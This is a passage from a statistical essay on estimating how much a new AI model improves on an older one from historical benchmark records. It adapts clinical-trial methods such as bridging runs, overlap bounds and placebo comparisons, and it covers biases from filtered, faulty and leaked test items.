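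The estimate is unbiased if the time trend is the same in every arm and adds to the treatment effects on the scale of the regression, even if the trend is not a sudden step. If the trend differs between arms, the adjustment is wrong. In simulations of a test designed to have a 2.5% false positive rate, the rate rose above 5% when treatment 1 improved less over time than the control did. In one set of simulations with yes/no outcomes, it rose above 10%. Bofill Roig and colleagues note that trends could differ between vaccines, because a new variant of a virus may reduce one vaccine's effectiveness more than another's.

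*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) later compared this regression with the Bayesian Time Machine, which estimates a smooth drift over time. Both methods assume a common trend, and both produced too many false positives when the trends differed. In a simulated trial with ten treatments, the regression's error rate stayed close to the intended level because the differences between arms averaged out. But the simulation drew those trends at random around the control group's trend, which is a favourable assumption.

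*Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues, 2024) recommends concentrating on the concurrent patients. Its example is a COVID-19 trial that compared remdesivir alone, the shared control, with remdesivir plus baricitinib. Some of the control patients had enrolled before the trial added baricitinib.

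| Analysis | Estimated change in recovery time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference, concurrent patients only | −1.33 days | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust, concurrent patients only | −1.30 days | 0.47 |
| Doubly robust, earlier controls included | −1.30 days | 0.47 |
| Regression, earlier controls included | −0.75 days | 0.45 |

The regression with earlier controls had the smallest standard error, but its estimate was little more than half the size of the others and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). A separate test rejected pooling the two groups of controls (p ≤ 0.001). Santacatterina and colleagues take this as a sign that the regression was misspecified.

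Including the earlier controls did not change the doubly robust estimate. The analysis adjusted for the date of entry, and a patient who enrolled before the trial added baricitinib could not have been a concurrent patient, so the earlier controls got a weight of zero. Recording the set-up fails in an AI evaluation for the same reason. The trial still had its concurrent controls, but an AI evaluator relying entirely on old records would have no controls left.

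The standard error fell from 0.58 to 0.47, probably because the analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics. Santacatterina and colleagues conclude that collecting good predictors of the outcome is more useful than adding earlier controls. For AI evaluations, this is another reason to rerun the older model, if it is still available, on a random sample of items.

### Bridging runs

If the older model is no longer available, the evaluator can estimate d by running a third model under both set-ups. This bridging run serves the same purpose as treatment 1 in the platform trial. The evaluator subtracts the third model's gain from the estimated lead. In the invented example, if the third model gains 10 points on the new items, the corrected lead is 17.5 − 10 = 7.5 points.

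The correction has its own uncertainty. Suppose the third model attempts all 400 new items under both set-ups, and 60 items change from fail to pass while 20 change from pass to fail. Its gain of 10 points has a standard error of about 2.2. If this error is independent of the original one, the combined standard error is about 4.0 points, and the interval for the new model's lead runs from −0.4 to 15.4. The estimate is now right, but the evaluator can no longer be confident that the new model leads. A much smaller bridging run would be nearly useless. Liu and Han calculate that a run of 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

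If the old software cannot run the new items, the third model can attempt the old items under both set-ups, but the evaluator then has to weight the results to match the new mix of easy and hard items. In the example, the new set-up adds 4 points on easy items and 12 on hard ones, an average of 5.6 points over the old set. Subtracting this unweighted average would leave an apparent lead of 11.9 points instead of 7.5.

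The main assumption is that the older model would have gained as much as the third model did. METR has published direct evidence on this. When it replaced its in-house evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. It then estimated each model's time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Vivaria (old) | Inspect (new) | Change |
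|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

If METR had used o3 as the bridge for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have predicted a horizon of about 101 minutes under Inspect, not 164. The intervals are wide (71 to 437 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Inspect), so much of this disagreement could be noise. But in paired tests across tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. On METR's revised task suite, the three models it ran in both systems showed only minor differences, so the shift may depend on the tasks as well as the model.

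In Liu and Han's results on the 445 ordinary tasks, moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 1.8 points and lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by 9.2. Using either model as a bridge for the other would have caused an error of 11 points, larger than the shift in the invented example.

A good bridging model should resemble the older model in ability and in the limits the set-up places on it, such as maximum output length. If the token budget has increased, a newer model may be a poor choice because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. The choice of scale also matters less when the bridging model and the older model have similar pass rates. If the bridging model rises from 50% to 60%, the same change in log-odds would raise the older model from 42.5% to about 52.6%, which is also a gain of about 10 points. If the bridging model instead rises from 85%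 to 95%, the same change in log-odds would raise the older model to about 71%. The new model would then be 11 points behind the older one, whereas adding 10 points to the older model's pass rate would put the new model 7.5 points ahead. We could not tell from the bridging data alone which scale was right.

Using several bridging models helps to show how much the shift varies. Suppose four models gain 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The uncertainty about the older model's gain is then at least 5 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 5.6 points. More bridging models would improve the estimate of the average shift, but they could not bring this figure below 5, because the older model may differ from the average. The calculation also assumes that the older model is typical of the group, which is doubtful if the bridging models are all much newer.

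### Tipping points and omitted variables

When no suitable bridging model exists, the evaluator can still use a tipping-point analysis to find how large the shift would have to be to change the conclusion. The evaluator subtracts a range of possible shifts from the estimated lead and its interval.

| Assumed shift for the older model (invented data) | New model's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
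| 0 points | 17.5 | 10.9 to 24.1 |
| 5 points | 12.5 | 5.9 to 19.1 |
| 10 points | 7.5 | 0.9 to 14.1 |
| 10.9 points | 6.6 | 0.0 to 13.2 |
| 17.5 points | 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 |

A shift of 10.9 points makes the lead statistically insignificant, and a shift of 17.5 points reduces it to zero. These intervals don't include uncertainty about the shift, so the one for a 10-point shift is narrower than the one from the bridging run.

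The table is useful only if the evaluator can say which shifts are plausible. If only the scaffold changed and both versions worked properly, Liu and Han's results suggest that a shift above 10.9 points is unlikely, though a few models have shown shifts that large. If the tools, token budget and grader all changed, their effects could add up to 17.5 points. It is better to choose a plausible range before calculating the lead, because an evaluator who has seen the result may be tempted to choose a range that preserves it.

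Omitted-variable bounds apply similar reasoning to an unrecorded feature of the items. In the simplest case, the feature is either present or absent, and its effect on the older model's score is the same everywhere. The resulting error in the predicted baseline has the size

effect of the feature on the score × difference in its frequency between the two sets,

comparing items with the same recorded features. A recorded feature can show what a large error would look like. For difficulty in the invented example, the formula gives 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 points, the same error as in the raw comparison. To eliminate the new model's lead of 17.5 points, an unrecorded feature would have to cause an error about 64% as large, and it would have to make the new items easier for the older model than old items with the same label. An error 40% as large would remove significance.

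Bertolini and colleagues suggest that comparability may be the strongest assumption in a single-arm trial, and they point to such methods for quantifying violations of it. The bounds are most useful when the unrecorded feature occurs in both sets and we can limit how much its frequency differs between them. A change in test conditions affects every new run and no old one, so the frequency differs by 100% and the error is the full effect of the change. The bound is then no more informative than the tipping-point analysis.

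## When the new items differ in kind or were chosen by earlier results

Evaluators often write a new test because models score near the maximum on the old one, so the new test tends to include tasks that the old one lacked. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example adds 100 items that need a web browser, and the new model passes 50 of them, which brings its total to 58% of 500 items. No old item needed a browser, so the old records contain no direct evidence about a fifth of the new test.

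### Weights when overlap is thin

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes structural violations of overlap, where some kind of case can never occur in one group, from practical violations, where it occurs very rarely. If the archive held only a few browser items, those few would have to represent all 100 new ones, and each archived item would get more weight the fewer there were.

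| Old browser items (invented data) | Propensity score | Weight of each | Change in baseline if one result flips | Standard error from browser items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 0.83 | 5 | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20 | 4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 20 points | 10 points |

The last column assumes that the older model passes half of such items. With only one browser item in the archive, a lucky pass by the older model could cut the new model's lead from 24 points to 4, and the archive's effective sample size would be only 24 items. With no browser items, the weight is undefined. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) shows the same instability in simulations, where the AIPW intervals grow wide and fluctuate around the true effect.

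Writing more new items does little to make the older model's baseline more precise, because that precision depends mainly on the old scores. In *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*, Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) study data in which cases without a recorded outcome greatly outnumber those with one. They show that a doubly robust estimate can still work, but its precision no longer improves at the usual rate as the total sample grows. An evaluator who adds new items to a fixed archive of old scores is in a similar position.

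### Dropping, extrapolating or bounding

One option is trimming, which here means dropping the browser items. The estimate of the new model's lead on the other 400 items is still 17.5 points and is as good as before. But it no longer covers the whole test, and browsing may have been the reason for writing a new one. Analysts often trim by dropping every case whose propensity score is too extreme. Susmann and colleagues note that the remaining population can be hard to interpret when there are many features. A plain rule such as "no browser needed" avoids this problem, and the evaluator can report the new model's score on the dropped items separately.

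We can also extrapolate with the outcome model. If the browser items are labeled "hard", the outcome model predicts a 30% pass rate for them. The older model's baseline on all 500 items is then 40%, and the new model leads by 18 points. A different outcome model, based mainly on item length, might predict 60%, which would reduce the lead to 12 points. We have no old browser items on which to measure either outcome model's errors, so we cannot use the doubly robust correction to determine which prediction is closer.

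The evaluator can also report bounds. Let q be the share of new items that the records do not cover, and m the older model's estimated mean on the rest. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so

(1 − q)m ≤ E[Y(0) | new] ≤ (1 − q)m + q.

Here q is 0.2 and m is 42.5%, so the older model's mean on all 500 items lies between 34% and 54%. This range is 20 points wide because 20% of the items are uncovered. The new model's lead is therefore between 4 and 24 points. Sampling error widens this to about −1.6 to 29.6 points, so the bounds alone do not establish a lead.

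These bounds still rely on comparability for the 400 covered items. If we dropped that assumption too, the older model's mean could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the lead anywhere from −42 to 58 points. Susmann and colleagues point out that worst-case bounds of this kind always include zero, whereas their own bounds can exclude zero when the uncovered group is small.

Bounds can be useful even when a few old browser items exist. With five of them, the 95% interval for their part of the baseline would be about 17.5 points wide, only slightly narrower than the 20 points we get by ignoring them. With one, the interval would be 39 points wide, so ignoring the item would give a narrower result. Susmann and colleagues formalise this choice with a threshold on the propensity score. Their confidence intervals stay valid over a range of thresholds, so an analyst can report the narrowest. In their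 simulations with thin overlap, these intervals were shorter than ordinary ones and contained the true value more often.

Evaluators usually know something about the uncovered items, which can narrow the bounds. If we assume that the older model would do no better on browser items than on other hard items, its pass rate on them is at most 30%, and the new model's lead is between 18 and 24 points. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* instead proposes calculating how irregular the outcomes would have to be to overturn the finding. Here, the lead would stop being statistically significant only if the older model passed about 92% of the browser items. That would be surprising for a model that passed 30% of the hard items, so the lead is more secure than the worst-case interval suggests.

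### A digital twin with and without data

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, analyzes patients with comparable cases in the data separately from those without. The simulated patients take a weight-loss drug, and the aim is to predict their weight if they stop after six months. Each digital twin is built on equations for the body's energy balance, and most versions add a learned term for whatever the equations miss. Patients who lost at least 12% of their weight early on and had no side effects never stopped at six months, so about 11% of the patients had no comparable cases.

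Cao fitted four twins to the same 2,000 patients and repeated the simulation 200 times. For covered patients, the plug-in estimates from the four twins had average biases ranging from −0.06 to −1.37 percentage points of weight loss. After the doubly robust correction, no bias exceeded 0.04 points, and the standard deviation of the estimates across the twins fell from 0.66 points to 0.03. For uncovered patients, a linear extrapolation that used no equations was off by 0.5 points from a true value of 5.7, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

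For the uncovered patients, Cao instead calculates the range of answers from all twins that fit the data and depart from the equations by at most a chosen amount. The data ruled out the exact equations and the smallest departures tried. At each larger limit tried, the range contained the true value in at least 99.5% of the simulations, but it was 1.7 to 3.0 points wide. The test was favourable because the learned term could represent the true departure. Cao has not yet applied the method to clinical data.

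An AI evaluator could use the relationship between task length and pass rate in place of the energy equations. If the old records stop at one-hour tasks, the evaluator could extend the curve to four-hour tasks, then show how the comparison changes if the older model's pass rate differs from the curve by 5, 10 or 20 percentage points. Even if several outcome models agreed on the one-hour tasks, that would not show that the curve holds for longer ones.

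### Bounding the effect of an untried model

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, consider a hospital that has run a randomized trial of software that alerts doctors to disease and now wants to install an updated version. For each patient, they check whether any version in the trial gave the same output that the update would give. If one did, the trial has relevant outcomes; otherwise, the outcome could be anything from the worst possible to the best. Because doctors may also respond differently to software they trust, Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same alert, more accurate software never leads to a worse outcome, and that accuracy makes no difference to the outcome when the software gives no alert.

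Their simulated trial has four equally common types of patient, numbered 0 to 3. One version alerts doctors to type 1, another alerts them to types 2 and 3, and a control group gets no alerts. The first proposed update would send alerts for types 1, 2 and 3, all of which received alerts in the trial. Ignoring sampling error, its survival rate must lie between 70% and 83%. The second would send alerts for types 0 and 1, but no type 0 patient had ever received one. Its survival rate is bounded between 36% and 63%, and nearly all of the width of that range comes from the type 0 patients. The second update predicts disease more accurately (62.5% against 47.5%), but the first saves more patients because its alerts go to those who benefit most.

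The method could be useful for studies of how much AI helps people, if the AI has only a few possible outputs. A chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer as its predecessor, so almost every case would count as uncovered unless the investigators grouped similar answers. The method also requires a randomized trial. Chen and Oberst recommend including several versions of the AI in the trial to cover more outputs and to test their assumptions about accuracy.

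### Test sets built from earlier failures

Old and new items can have the same recorded features and still differ because of how people selected them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), for example, tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review, and the final set has 2,500 expert-written questions. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, removed every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466 of 68,214.

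If a model used to filter the items later serves as the older model in a comparison, its results from the filtering are a poor baseline. For example, if a developer drafts 800 items, runs the older model once on each, and keeps the 400 it fails, that model's recorded score on the kept items is 0%.

Suppose first that the earlier model had a 50% chance on every item, so its failures were bad luck. On a new attempt, it and an equally capable new model would both score 50%. If we used the earlier model's recorded 0% instead, the new model would appear to lead by 50 points.

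Now suppose the failures were stable: the older model always passes half of the drafts and always fails the other half. The recorded 0% is then correct, but an outcome model trained on unfiltered items with the same features would predict 50%. If the new model scored 20% on the kept items, it would be 20 points better than the older model but would appear 30 points worse. The doubly robust estimator would make the same mistake, because the kept items are harder than their features suggest, so comparability fails.

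Most real cases fall between these extremes. If p is the older model's chance of passing a draft item, with mean m and variance v across the drafts, then the probability of keeping the item is 1 − p. The older model's expected score on a new attempt at the kept items is therefore

E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − m) = m − v / (1 − m).

When all items have the same p, v is zero and the score is m. When every p is 0 or 1, the score is zero. Estimating v takes repeated runs.

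*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) provides such runs for 100 research-level mathematics questions. Questions were accepted only if at most three of five models answered them correctly, and three of those models then attempted each question 20 times. GPT-5.5 was correct in 52% of its runs. It got 27 questions right every time, 25 wrong every time, and had mixed results on the other 48. From these counts we can estimate that, if someone kept only the questions GPT-5.5 failed on one attempt, it would pass roughly 16% of them on the next, so a baseline of 0% would be too low and 52% would be far too high. For Claude Opus 4.7, which was correct in 15% of its runs, the estimate is about 8%.

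Filtering can also disadvantage models related to the one used as the filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a model never rose in rank when it and the filter used the same pretrained model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reduces this risk by filtering its factual questions with five open-weight models instead of the commercial models it evaluates.

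If the filter models have open weights, the evaluator can also correct for this selection by running them on the old items and recording, as one more feature, whether all of them failed. The old items that all the filter models failed then supply the baseline for the new ones, if there are enough. If the older model was itself the filter, the evaluator needs at least two stored runs of it on each old item, one to apply the filter and another to use as the score.

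This repair is impossible without the filtering model. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) aimed to write a fresh equivalent of the test, but the version of GPT-3 used for filtering was no longer available, so it covered only the unfiltered questions. It could do this because TruthfulQA labels the two groups.

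### Attacks that worked before

People who collect attack prompts usually keep the ones that succeeded, so the errors are in the opposite direction. If 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of making the older model give a harmful answer, about 200 will succeed, and the older model's recorded failure rate on those 200 will be 100%. If it were tested on them again, it would fail about 20% of the time. A new model that was no safer would also fail about 20% of the time, but would seem to have improved by 80 percentage points.

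If the same 200 prompts always work on the older model, its recorded failure rate of 100% is correct, and a prediction of 20% based on all 1,000 prompts is far too low. A new model that failed on 60% of those 200 prompts would be 40 points safer on them than the older model, but would look 40 points less safe when compared with the prediction.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks have some of this selection, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The GPT-5.5 system card reports scores for the latest versions of earlier models, so it does not simply count the original failures against them. But even with fresh runs, the test concentrates on the older models' weak points, so a new model with just as many weak points elsewhere would still look safer.

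The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *GPT 5.5* about OpenAI's test of false statements. The test uses conversations that users had flagged, and thezvi expects this to give any new model a small edge. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from production and from human attackers. How much of that difference comes from selection depends on which models' failures the requests came from.

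### Failures caused by faulty items

A model may fail an item every time because the answer key is wrong. Keeping only the items an older model failed raises the share of these faulty items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong key, and the older model passes 80% of the sound ones. It fails 190 sound items and all 50 faulty ones, so faulty items rise from 5% of the drafts to 21% of the kept set. If both models fail every faulty item, a 20-point lead on the kept sound items shrinks to about 16 points on the whole kept set.

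*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically meaningless. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six benchmarks it audited and concluded that these benchmarks substantially understate what leading models can do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

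Answers from strong models can help find these faults. During their evaluation, Stump and colleagues corrected four reference answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### Leaked items

If the older model saw the old items during training, its recorded scores may partly reflect memory. In the running example, it passed 60 of the 200 old hard items. Suppose 40 of those 60 had leaked and it had memorised the answers. Then it passed only 20 of the other 160, or 12.5%. If we use that rate for hard items, its baseline on the original 400 new items falls from 42.5% to 29.4%, and the new model's lead grows from 17.5 points to 30.6.

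Weighting makes this error larger. Only 4% of the old items leaked, which raised the older model's raw average by 3.5 points. But the leaked items were all hard, and hard items have a weight of 1.5, so the leak raised the weighted baseline by 13.1 points. The outcome model is trained on the same inflated scores, so the correction does not remove the error.

When the test measures a dangerous capability, understating the new model's lead makes the increase in danger look smaller than it is, so the error is not a cautious one. In a test of refusals, the older model's recorded failure rate is too low if the developer trained it to refuse the exact prompts in the old test. The new model then looks less safe, compared with the older one, than it is.

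A recorded score can also be too high if the developer tried several prompts on the test and reported the best result, even if nothing leaked into training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this a winner's curse and show that it can change conclusions about which system to deploy. If ten prompts each had a true pass rate of 70% and their errors were independent, the best score on 1,000 items would be about 2 percentage points too high on average. The excess would be smaller if the prompts tended to fail on the same items.

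Leaks of the new items affect the new model's score instead. Stump and colleagues published their questions, without answers, in June 2026, before any of the models they tested that September came out. The best single-run score rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, but the later models also had web search and could run code. Stump and colleagues warn that exposure to the questions and to related papers may account for part of the rise.

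### What the evaluator can detect

Only some of these problems leave a trace in the records.

| Problem | What the records can show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| No old items of a recorded kind | The gap itself, from a simple count | Nothing more is needed to find it |
| A difference in kind that nobody recorded | Nothing | Experts reading both sets of items |
| Selection by results | Sometimes a suspicious score of exactly 0% or 100% | The developer's account of the filter, the rejected drafts and repeated runs |
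| Faulty items | Items that even strong models always fail | An expert audit of the items and their answer keys |
| Leaked items | Sometimes higher scores on items published before the model's training ended | Fresh items of the same difficulty, if the older model can still run |

The evaluator can check for gaps in coverage before anyone runs the new model, while there is still time to write fewer uncovered items or plan for bounds. Selection is harder to detect because the kept items can look ordinary once the developer has discarded the rejected drafts. Running the older model repeatedly on the kept items measures its performance only on those items and cannot recover the features and scores of the discarded drafts.

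Evidence that test items leaked into training data is often ambiguous. A model may do better on items published before its training ended because it saw them or because they are easier. The model's outputs can provide stronger evidence. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Benchmark Inflation* compares scores on an old test with scores on newly written items, after checking that the two sets are similarly difficult, and attributes any statistically significant gap to some form of gaming of the evaluation. Benchmark developers can make such checks easier by keeping some items private from the start, as with Humanity's Last Exam. If the older model has been retired and was never scored on private items, the evaluator may be unable to tell how much of its record reflects memorization.

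## Testing the method where the answer is known

An evaluator cannot tell from the old records alone whether comparability holds, but can run the whole method on a case with a known answer and see how far off the estimate is. A large error means that something is wrong, even if the cause is unclear.

Medical statisticians test the method with a placebo comparison. They take the control group from a finished randomized trial and treat it as if it were the treated group of a single-arm trial. They then compare these patients with historical controls, using the usual outcome model, weights and correction. Neither group received the new drug, so the true effect is zero. If the estimate is further from zero than chance would explain, the method has failed.

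### Trials in ALS and Huntington's disease

Bertolini and colleagues made this comparison with two randomized trials. One tested celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, in patients with ALS. The other, called 2CARE, tested coenzyme Q10, a dietary supplement, in patients with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Neither treatment showed a benefit. They compared each trial's treated patients with historical controls and measured how far the resulting estimate was from the trial's own estimate of the effect.

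| | ALS trial | Huntington's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control and treated patients | 99 and 201 | 303 and 297 |
| Historical controls | 4,643 | 12,775 |
| Patients used to train the outcome model | 13,496 | 19,446 |
| Outcomes compared | 2, after 12 months | 4, after 4 years |
| Average error, AIPW | 6% | about 14% |
| Average error, plug-in | 11% | about 14% |
| Average error, matching and weighting alone | 11% | 20% to 23% |

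The errors are absolute values, expressed as percentages of the outcome's standard deviation among historical patients. On the main ALS scale, which measures how well patients carry out everyday functions, the standard deviation was about 7.5 points, so 6% is a little under half a point. The Huntington's comparison required more adjustment because the historical patients were much healthier at the start than the trial patients. Their average motor score, where higher means worse symptoms, was 12, compared with about 28 in the trial.

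AIPW did best or joint best in both trials, but Bertolini and colleagues caution against reading much into this. All the 95% intervals in the ALS trial included zero, as did most of those in the Huntington's trial. Only 1,103 of the historical ALS patients had a score on the main scale after 12 months, and only 437 had the other outcome, a measure of lung capacity. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 20% to 60% of the number of historical records in the two trials. With 99 control patients, and assuming the patients' features do not help to predict the outcome, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 21% to 29% of a standard deviation. An unbiased method would then show an average error of 9% to 12% by chance, so the difference between 6% and 11% is almost no evidence about which method is better.

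The 14% in the Huntington's trial is harder to attribute to chance. If all 303 control patients had four-year scores, the same calculation would give an average chance error of 5% or 6%. The trial stopped early, so fewer patients probably had those scores, which would make the chance error larger, but some of the 14% may still be real bias.

The gain in precision is clearer. Compared with matching each trial patient to one historical patient, the other methods typically reduced the variance by 40% to 60%, which makes an interval 23% to 37% narrower. The plug-in estimate and AIPW reduced it most. However, one-to-one matching is easy to beat because it ignores most of the historical patients.

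The treated patients also add less evidence than they seem to, because their actual outcomes enter both the estimate from historical controls and the trial's own estimate. If the trial's estimate is a simple difference between its two groups, those outcomes cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other, leaving only the difference between the trial's control group and the predicted baseline. Both tests of the ALS trial therefore depend on the same 99 control patients. Two trials are a small sample, and the team that chose them works for a company that sells digital twins.

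### Thinning the overlap

Bertolini and colleagues then made the comparison harder by removing the historical patients who most resembled those in the trial. They drew new historical pools in which each patient's chance of selection was proportional to

[(1 − e) / e]^β,

where e is the propensity score. With β = 0, every patient has the same chance. With β = 1, a patient with a propensity score of 0.1 is nine times as likely to enter the pool as one with a score of 0.5. They drew 20 pools for each value of β and repeated the analysis on each.

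As overlap shrank, the average error of all four methods grew, but the plug-in estimate had the smallest error. Its outcome model could still use data from patients who did not meet the trial's entry criteria, whereas weighting relied on the few who resembled the trial patients. The plug-in's variance was also the most stable, but partly because the calculation treated the fitted outcome model as exact.

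This supports using the plug-in estimate when the weights become extreme. But extrapolation may be safer for a disease that progresses gradually than for an AI model given its first browser tasks.

Wang and colleagues used simulations to compare the false positive rates of ten methods. When overlap was poor, TMLE with flexible machine learning greatly underestimated uncertainty and far too often found effects that did not exist. AIPW with the same machine learning had a milder version of this problem. Matching on the propensity score kept the false positive rate closest to the intended 5%, although its estimates were generally less accurate when overlap was good. Wang and colleagues recommend matching as the main analysis if investigators cannot justify the overlap assumption in advance, but matching may leave out some of the treated patients.

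### Five diabetes trials

In *External control arm analysis* (2022), Loiseau, Trichelair and colleagues ran many more comparisons, using five trials of the diabetes drug canagliflozin. They replaced a group of patients in one trial with a group given the same treatment in another. The outcome was the change after 12 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and they adjusted for 40 features chosen by a clinician.

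In nine comparisons, both groups received the same treatment, so the true effect was zero. In another 19, the treatments differed, and the team compared the result with that of the original randomized trial.

| Method | Average error, true effect zero | Intervals containing zero | Average difference from the trial's estimate | Same verdict on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.076 | 7 of 9 | 0.073 | 14 of 19 |
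| Matching | 0.068 | 9 of 9 | 0.062 | 14 of 19 |
| Weighting alone | 0.059 | 9 of 9 | 0.059 | 15 of 19 |
| Plug-in | 0.048 | 8 of 9 | 0.047 | 15 of 19 |
| Doubly robust | 0.057 | 9 of 9 | 0.056 | 16 of 19 |

The plug-in estimate had the smallest average error, but one of its intervals excluded zero. The doubly robust intervals were about 30% wider in the nine comparisons with no true effect, and all contained zero. Loiseau and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. With 250 patients in total, the doubly robust method was 10 to 15 percentage points less likely than the plug-in to detect a real effect, while with 1,000 patients the two were similar. They suggest the plug-in for samples below about 100 and consider the doubly robust method a reasonable choice above 500.

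These trials were a fairly easy test because there was little bias to remove. The trials had recruited similar patients, and the team kept only those with similar background treatment, so seven of the nine intervals contained zero even with no adjustment. The 28 comparisons also reused groups from the same five trials, so they provide much less evidence than 28 separate trials would. Loiseau's team works at Owkin, a company that applies machine learning to medicine, so this replication also comes from industry.

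### A hidden confounder

A placebo comparison can miss a serious bias when samples are small. Wang and colleagues simulated trials with about 50 treated patients and a true effect of 1. In one set of simulations, they added a confounder and withheld it from the analysis. All ten methods, including the doubly robust ones, were substantially biased, and they concluded that no choice of method could fix this.

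Based on the simulation's formulas, the hidden confounder's average differed between the two groups by only about 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.1 that analysts usually accept as good balance. But it influenced the outcome more than three times as strongly as the strongest recorded feature. The resulting bias was about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the true effect.

With 50 treated patients, the chance error in a single estimate is about 0.75, so one placebo comparison would almost certainly not reveal a bias of 0.26. The average error would reach twice its standard error only after more than 30 independent comparisons, all with the same bias. An interval that contains zero is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and the size of the errors over many comparisons is more informative.

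### The same test for AI models

An AI evaluator can run a placebo comparison with any older model that has attempted both the old and the new items. The evaluator hides the model's scores on the new items, estimates their average from its old records, and compares the estimate with the actual average. Suppose in the invented example the estimate is 42.5% and the model actually scored 46.5%. The method would have overstated a new model's lead over this older model by 4 points.

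Some evaluators probably have suitable data already. METR, for example, re-estimated 14 models on its revised task suite. The tasks it added could serve as the new items, and the models' earlier results as the historical records.

It may seem that 20 older models would provide 190 tests, one for each pair, with the weaker model playing the older one and the stronger model playing the new one. But the stronger model's average on the new items appears in both the estimated lead and the true lead, so it cancels, as the treated patients' outcomes did in the ALS trial:

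error = older model's actual average on the new items − its estimated average.

Comparing the same older model with ten different new models would give the same error ten times, so 20 older models provide at most 20 distinct errors for each change of test. Including more changes of test, such as from 2024 to 2025 and from 2025 to 2026, would be more useful than forming more pairs of models.

The test also has to be as difficult as the real comparison. If the evaluator randomly splits one set of items in half and calls the halves old and new, comparability and overlap hold almost automatically, and nearly any sensible method will pass. A real revision of the items, written at a different time and perhaps by different people, is better. Reporting the error of the raw comparison shows how much there was to correct. If that error is already small, as in most of the diabetes comparisons, a good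 result is weak evidence that the adjustment works.

The choice of runs determines which problems the test can detect. If the evaluator runs the older models on both sets of items with today's software, the errors include unrecorded differences between the items but not the effect of changing the software. To include that effect, the evaluator has to take the old scores from the original records and the new ones from today's set-up. Like bridging models, the test models should resemble the older model in the real comparison, although the models that can still be run are often newer.

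The hidden scores can easily influence the prediction by accident. For example, the evaluator may have estimated the new items' difficulty from a table that includes the test model's results. In that case, the evaluator needs to remove those results and estimate the difficulty again. The evaluator should also choose the features and the type of outcome model before looking at the errors. Trying ten outcome models and keeping the best would bring back the winner's curse, unless the evaluator sets aside other test models and other revisions for a final check.

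When safety failures are rare, even a careful test may miss a large error in the prediction. In the invented safety test described earlier, the older model's predicted failure rate on the new mix was 0.78%, or about three failures in 400 items. Chance alone could easily produce anything from zero to seven failures, so a prediction that was wrong by a factor of two would usually pass.

### Using past errors to widen the interval

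The errors from these tests can make the interval in the real comparison more realistic. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example tests the method on 20 older models, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Variances add when the sources of error are independent, so the spread beyond sampling noise is

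√(5.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 4 points.

This extra spread could come from unrecorded features or from changes in test conditions that affected some models more than others. The standard error in the real comparison was 3.4 points, and including the extra spread raises it to

√(3.4² + 4²) ≈ 5.2 points.

The 95% interval for the new model's lead widens from 10.9–24.1 to about 7–28 points. The new model is still ahead, but a lead of 8 points is now plausible.

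More items would narrow the interval less than the usual formula predicts. With four times as many old and new items, the sampling error would halve to 1.7 points, but the extra 4 points of error would remain. The interval would then be about 9 to 26 points, whereas ignoring past errors would give 14.2 to 20.8.

The estimate of the extra spread is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 7 points with 20 independent errors, and from zero to about 15 with five errors and the same standard deviation. An evaluator with only a few test models should show how the conclusion changes across that range instead of adding a single figure.

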